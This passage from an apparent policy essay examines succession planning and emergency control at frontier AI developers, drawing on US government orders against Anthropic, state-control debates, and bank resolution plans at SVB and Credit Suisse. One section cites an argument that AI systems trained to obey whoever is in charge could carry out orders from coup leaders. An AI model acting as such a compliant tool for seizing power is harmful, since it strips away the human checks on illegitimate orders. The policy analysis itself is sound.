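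Lutnick withdrew the requirement on June 30, after 18 days, in a letter to the co-founder Tom Brown (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic resolved this dispute far faster than the one with the Pentagon. It was willing to fix a flaw in its safeguards, but it considered the two military restrictions essential to its purpose.

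The order's ban on access by foreign employees could also disrupt a succession plan. If the only deputy who understood a model was a Canadian citizen without US residence, she could have lost access to it that evening. A company should check that enough of its deputies and key holders could still act lawfully under such an order.

### The case for state control

An elected government has a better claim than most to take over when a private company fails. Voters can remove it, it must answer to courts and legislators, and it can pay staff and electricity bills from the first day. A founder's heir or the winner of a bankruptcy auction may meet none of these conditions. If a developer's model is helping criminals attack hospitals and nobody with legal authority remains at the company, few people would object to officials stopping the model.

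Governments have taken control of other essential companies. In September 2008, a US federal agency did so with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which supported much of the American mortgage market, under a law Congress had passed that summer. The agency replaced both chief executives within days, but most of the staff stayed and mortgage lending continued. Iraq's ministries lacked this continuity of staff and operations in 2003.

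Another argument is that military decisions belong to the government even when a company is healthy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for underweighting the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know the model will work. If several suppliers each imposed different limits, unelected executives would be making part of the country's defence policy.

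### The danger of concentrated power

A government that seized a frontier model would already control the army, the police and tax records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who try to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace some of them. In August 1991, three Soviet commanders reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear orders from the coup's leaders, whereas an AI system trained to obey whoever was in charge would follow such orders.

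The Pentagon dispute makes this concern harder to dismiss. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, which would be among the most valuable uses to a government trying to stay in power. A judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for objecting publicly. The government denies this, and the D.C. Circuit sided with the government. Even so, planners cannot assume that officials will use emergency powers only for safety.

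Temporary control can also continue indefinitely. The agency that took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 still controlled them in August 2026. The law largely prevents courts from interfering with the agency's decisions as conservator, and the agency cited that protection in Anthropic's case.

State control is easiest to justify when a developer has no functioning leadership and its models are causing serious harm, and hardest when the leaders are in place and simply disagree with the government. A law could reflect this by letting officials keep models running or stop them, but not retrain them or put them to new uses, and by ending the officials' control after 30 days unless a judge renewed it. The United States has no such law for AI developers, so in an emergency officials would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

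### Proposals for public ownership and emergency powers

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have made developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and hand over the weights on request. The department would also have drawn up options for Congress, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of that year.

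The Trump administration chose partial ownership in other industries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and in August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in an AI developer would give taxpayers a share of the profits, but it would not let officials choose a new chief executive or halt a model.

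In June 2026, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Such a power would be narrower than nationalisation and more predictable than a secret letter. By October, Anthropic was warning investors about possible nationalisation (Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026)).

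### What a company can prepare

A developer can lawfully prepare to receive a government order, check that it is genuine, comply with it narrowly and challenge it quickly. Most of this preparation costs little.

- A contact list with lawyers who know procurement, export and criminal law, at least one of whom has a security clearance. The June order arrived after five on a Friday.
- A way to check that an order is real, such as the call-back rule for deputies, because a forged order would be an excellent way to make a company switch off its models or hand over its weights.
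- A record of every order, with the time it arrived, who signed it, the law it cites, what it requires and who at the company knows about it.
- A rule that the board, and any trust or foundation that elects directors, hears of an order within hours. Some national security orders forbid disclosure, but they generally allow the company to consult a lawyer and tell the people needed to comply.
- Draft instructions for cloud partners, since the company may have to ask them to restrict a model in the middle of the night.
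- Technical means to comply with part of an order, which Anthropic lacked in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

The record matters because deadlines can be short. Under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days from notice to challenge an exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter on March 4 and the formal determination on March 19, so its deadline was either May 3 or May 18, depending on which document counted as notice. Anthropic avoided the problem by filing on March 9. An interim leader should also assume the earlier deadline.

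### What it cannot refuse

A developer has to obey a valid court order, search warrant, priority order or export restriction, even one it thinks is mistaken. Suing suspends the order only if a judge agrees. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war (MeriTalk). Anthropic had estimated that harm at up to billions of dollars.

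The company must not delete its weights or send them abroad to keep them from the government. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. Dividing the decryption key among people in several countries would not be a lawful way to avoid complying either. An American judge might have no power over a key holder abroad, but could still punish the company and its officers for not doing what they could to comply.

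A company can decline a request that has no legal force, even from a cabinet secretary. It can refuse to sign a contract or leave a voluntary scheme, such as the audits in the White House accord of September 2026. It may lose business or favour as a result. Staff should therefore ask every official what law requires the company to comply, and pass the answer to a lawyer before they act.

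## Testing a succession plan: what bank resolution plans show

A developer can write a careful succession plan and still not know whether it would work. Large banks have had this problem for longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required them to write resolution plans, which set out how to wind up or transfer a failing firm while its vital services continue. In March 2023, two banks with resolution plans, Silicon Valley Bank in California and Credit Suisse in Switzerland, collapsed within ten days of each other.

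### How a living will works

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banking groups to write plans explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Bankers call these plans living wills. The law at first covered groups with at least $50 billion in assets, and Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Chair Provides Resolution Planning Updates*.

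A living will covers four main subjects:

- Critical services are the computer systems, staff and suppliers that a bank's most important businesses share. The bank has to record who provides each one, so that it does not stop when part of the group fails.
- Legal entities are the separate companies that make up the group. The bank has to show which company owns or does what, and which ones it could sell.
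- Funding in failure is the cash that each important subsidiary would need after lenders and customers had started to leave.
- Triggers are warning levels, such as a minimum amount of cash, at which the directors must take a particular step.

The Federal Reserve reviews the plans together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. If both agencies find a serious weakness, the bank has to correct it by a deadline. If it misses the deadline, they can demand more capital or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of its business.

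### The five plans that failed in 2016

According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks in April 2016: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each failed with only one agency, and Citigroup failed with neither.

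The table groups the main weaknesses described in the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* and adds a comparable weakness at an AI developer.

| Weakness | Banks | Comparable weakness at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimates of the cash needed in a failure | Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, State Street | Nobody has worked out what 90 days of computing would cost |
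| Incomplete list of shared services | Bank of New York Mellon, State Street, Wells Fargo | Nobody has listed the people and suppliers who keep a model running |
| Legal structure too hard to take apart | Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | It is unclear which subsidiary owns the weights or signed the cloud contract |
| Vague triggers | Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase | The plan sets no time at which a deputy takes over |
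| Material errors | Wells Fargo | The list of deputies includes people who have left |

Reviewers found all these problems on paper, years before anyone needed the plans. But Gould (2026), who heads the agency that supervises national banks and used to draft such plans, complains that regulators failed the banks' plans for not meeting unpublished expectations. Anyone who grades AI developers' plans should publish the criteria first.

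### Silicon Valley Bank's 99 days

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) filed its plan under the FDIC's own rule for large individual banks, which Hill (2025), in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, distinguishes from the Dodd-Frank requirement. A plan under the FDIC's rule is meant to help the FDIC take over the bank. The FDIC paused this requirement in November 2018 and restored it in January 2021 for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Without the pause, SVB would probably have filed a plan in 2019. It filed its first on December 1, 2022, 99 days before it failed.

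FDIC staff were still reviewing SVB's resolution plan on the day the bank failed. They told GAO (2023) that the plan named no potential buyers and did not explain how much cash the bank would need or how it would communicate in a crisis.

The FDIC's model timeline allowed 90 days for the last stage before a large regional bank closed, but the agency had one day with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). On Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion and arranged to withdraw another $100 billion the next day (Gruenberg, *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023*, 2024). The FDIC division that handles failed banks first received access to SVB's resolution plan that Thursday. California's regulator closed the bank at 11:15 on Friday morning.

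The FDIC invited bids on Saturday evening and set a deadline of Sunday afternoon. It received one valid bid, which would have cost its insurance fund too much. The government then guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, and the FDIC moved them to a temporary "bridge bank" that it ran. First Citizens, another bank, bought most of the business two weeks later.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General also found a succession problem inside the FDIC. The agency's guidance created an "Executive Lead" to direct the response to a large failure, but did not establish who would appoint this person or how staff would learn of the appointment. During the crisis, some staff did not know who the Executive Lead was or what that person could decide. Divisions duplicated work and sent the failed banks' employees overlapping requests for data.

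The divisions had not rehearsed such a failure together. Someone had proposed a full simulation in 2022, but it had not taken place. That November, staff in one division held an exercise about Signature Bank, discussed three questions, and concluded that the FDIC would probably liquidate the bank. Signature failed four months later, two days after SVB, and the FDIC kept it open as a bridge bank instead.

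Some of the FDIC's other preparations did work, and none of these depended on correctly predicting how SVB would fail. Its lawyers had template documents for setting up bridge banks, and it quickly found a chief executive for each through an existing search programme. It also quickly offered retention payments to thousands of bank employees, using packages designed for the purpose.

### Credit Suisse's unused plan

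Credit Suisse had a much better plan and more warning. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had given it full marks for resolution planning months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). FINMA began intensive crisis preparations in summer 2022. On Saturday, March 18, 2023, it sent foreign regulators nearly final legal documents for a restructuring.

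According to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, FINMA would then have wiped out the shareholders, turned the bank's special "bail-in" bonds into new shares and appointed new managers. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with plenty of capital.

On Sunday the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse instead. American banks had just failed, and the authorities feared that large losses for Credit Suisse's bondholders would spread the panic. They thought a merger would reassure customers immediately. The government issued an emergency decree that let the deal go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The resolution plan did not provide for selling the whole bank, although FINMA had separately asked Credit Suisse to prepare for a sale.

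FINMA (2023) later admitted that Credit Suisse could not carry out some of the recovery measures that FINMA had reviewed and approved. It promised to check more closely whether such measures would work. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) also blames the government for the lack of a law letting the state back emergency loans to a failing bank. Other financial centres had such laws, but Switzerland had delayed its own for years. Officials had prepared a draft, though, so the government could introduce the measure by decree that weekend.

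### Whether the planning helped

Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, defended the planning because it had given the authorities options they had lacked ten years earlier, Swissinfo reported. The Financial Stability Board similarly concluded that the restructuring was a workable alternative, and that years of joint preparation had helped regulators in different countries act quickly. But both bodies had helped build the system they were judging. Having an alternative probably also strengthened the government's position in the merger talks, since it did not have to accept whatever UBS offered.

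Gould is more sceptical. He points out that neither SVB nor Credit Suisse followed its plan, and he has found no clear evidence that the FDIC's bank-level plans help it handle large failures. He also cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that failed banks have cost the FDIC at least $45 billion extra over 15 years. The plans became compulsory during that period, but so much else changed after 2008 that the timing is weak evidence of whether they caused the extra cost. Gould would keep the Dodd-Frank plans, partly because the managers of a bankrupt company actually have to propose how to reorganise it.

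Planning can help even when a bank does not follow its plan. At SVB, the template documents and staff payments were useful even though the plan was not, and the Swiss authorities had two prepared options to choose from. Nobody can know how either weekend would have gone without planning, but the preparations that clearly helped were ones that people could use in many different crises.

The FDIC requires each bank to submit a list of key employees, but Hill, who now chairs the agency, thinks it is more valuable for a bank to be able to produce an accurate list on the day it fails. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut the information in its bank-level plans by more than half, according to S&P Global. It also proposed a discount on insurance fees for banks that pass a test of how well they can fill an online data room for potential buyers, Sullivan & Cromwell reports. The discount is 0.005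 percentage points, or $10 million a year for a bank that pays fees on $200 billion. The Dodd-Frank requirement is not changing for now, according to Freshfields.

### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could use most of what is in a bank's plan. Like a bank, the developer depends on shared services, such as the security team and the cloud partners, and needs to know which subsidiary holds each contract.

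The developer also needs to estimate how much it would have to spend if its leadership collapsed. Renting 100,000 older chips for 90 days, at the $4.8 million a day calculated earlier, would cost $432 million. Promising 200 essential employees $500,000 each to stay for those 90 days would add $100 million. A board that had set aside $532 million, and authorised several deputies to spend it, could keep the models running while it looked for a new leader.

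An AI developer would find it harder to reproduce the powers and money behind a bank's plan. Insured depositors have little reason to panic, because the FDIC will repay them. An AI developer's staff have no such guarantee, and in 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit within three days of Sam Altman's removal as CEO. Paying staff to stay would reduce the risk of mass departures, but it might not persuade people who objected to the new leader.

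AI developers also have no equivalent of a bank resolution authority, an agency with legal power to take over a failing firm. The FDIC took charge of Silicon Valley Bank in a morning, whereas a court might need weeks to appoint a custodian for an AI company. Until then, the deputies would have only the authority that the company's documents gave them.

A frontier developer also has no ready buyer. The FDIC listed 24 potential bidders for SVB but received only one valid bid. The few companies with enough data centres to serve a frontier model's customers are mostly competitors. A quick sale to one of them would put two developers' models under the same control, much as the UBS merger left Switzerland with a single global bank. A succession plan should therefore aim to keep the developer independent under its own deputies, with a sale as the last resort.

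A bank's Dodd-Frank plan assumes that its managers will still be there to file for bankruptcy and hand over information. An AI developer has to plan for managers who are missing or fighting each other, so the plan's triggers must work without their cooperation.

California's Senate Bill 53 does not require developers to submit or rehearse a resolution plan. Legislators could add this duty by requiring a short plan, publishing the grading criteria and testing developers without notice. They could bar a developer that failed from releasing more capable models until it had fixed the problem, a penalty similar to the limits on growth that banks face.

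### An exercise from hour 0 to day 90

Suppose a developer has six directors and one empty board seat. At 11 pm on a Thursday, its chief executive can no longer be reached. Three directors support the chief operating officer, who is first on the emergency list. The other three say the list is out of date and support a co-founder.

At 1 am, the co-founder asks the developer's cloud partner to copy the model weights to a new account. Twenty minutes later, the chief operating officer asks the partner to cut off the co-founder's access. The partner's night manager calls the developer to ask whose orders to follow.

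The company could rehearse the first 24 hours in real time and the rest as a tabletop exercise over two more days. It should use a test model in a separate account, so that a mistake cannot cut off real customers. The cloud partner's night staff should take part, because they would have to answer the question in a real crisis.

| Time | Question | Evidence of a pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
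| Hour 0 to 1 | Who takes urgent decisions? | The duty officer tries both agreed channels, and within an hour the first deputy takes over urgent decisions | Staff wait for someone else to act, or two people give orders |
| Hour 2 | Whose orders does the cloud partner follow? | The night manager finds the authorised names in the contract, calls back on a known number and keeps the model running | The manager obeys the more famous caller, or switches the model off to be safe |
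| Hour 24 | Where are the weights, and who can reach them? | Staff produce a current list of copies and key holders that matches the access records | The list names people who have left, or misses a copy |
| Hour 72 | What happens if the board is still split? | The emergency rule renews itself, and lawyers have a request to the court ready to file | Each half of the board appoints its own chief executive |
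| Day 7 | Can the company keep its staff and pay its bills? | Deputies approve the payments, essential staff have offers to stay, and every monitoring shift is full | The bank rejects a payment, or nobody knows which staff are essential |
| Day 30 | Could an outsider take charge? | A person playing a court-appointed custodian can restrict a model and restore it, using only the company's documents and remaining staff | Only one or two absent engineers know how |
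| Day 90 | Has the emergency ended? | The board appoints a permanent chief executive or votes to extend the interim one, and closes all temporary access | The interim leader carries on without a vote, or emergency passwords still work |

At hour 2, the partner does not have to decide who is chief executive, because the correct answer depends on the action requested. Under the 72-hour rule suggested earlier, nobody may copy the weights, so the manager should refuse the co-founder's request. Suspending a senior employee's access requires two officers to agree, so the chief operating officer's request has to wait until the head of safety agrees.

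The organiser should record how long each answer takes. If the partner needs three hours to find the right names in the first exercise and 15 minutes in the next, the company has evidence that it is improving. The organiser can also ask the key holders to restore a test file, to see whether enough of them respond.

Passing one exercise is weak evidence that a succession plan works. If each exercise is an independent and realistic test, a plan that would fail in one crisis out of five has an 80% chance of passing one and a 41% chance of passing four in a row. The company should therefore repeat the exercise with different people missing and different sides in the dispute.

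A rehearsal can show whether people know the procedure and have the means to carry it out, which is more than the FDIC knew about its own divisions before SVB failed. But no rehearsal can fully test loyalty. Staff who follow the chief operating officer in an exercise may follow the co-founder when their jobs and shares are at stake. In 2023, OpenAI's directors misjudged whom their staff would follow.

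### What outside auditors could check

Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what to measure. Whether they examine succession plans will probably depend on those standards.

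An auditor could check the basic documents in a few days. The auditor would confirm that the deputies still work at the company and have agreed to serve, that the cloud contracts name the same people as the board's resolutions, and that the company has removed access for key holders who left. Where the successors' names are secret, as with Anthropic's founders, an outside law firm could confirm to the auditor that a signed list exists.

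Documents alone would not be enough to show that a succession plan works. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, conducted 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and had legal powers that no AI auditor has, yet it approved measures that the bank could not carry out. An auditor should choose the date and scenario of an exercise, keep them secret from the participants, and watch the cloud partner's staff respond. Even then, the auditor could not prove that nobody had made an unrecorded copy of the weights.

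The company also pays its auditor, and the accord is voluntary. The Federal Reserve could restrict a bank that ignored its findings, but an auditor can usually only report what it finds. A chief executive who has avoided naming a deputy has a reason to keep such a report quiet, so the auditor should send it to the whole board and to any trust or foundation that elects directors. Nvidia had no known succession plan when Jensen Huang resigned in November, and an auditor could have reported this to its directors months earlier.
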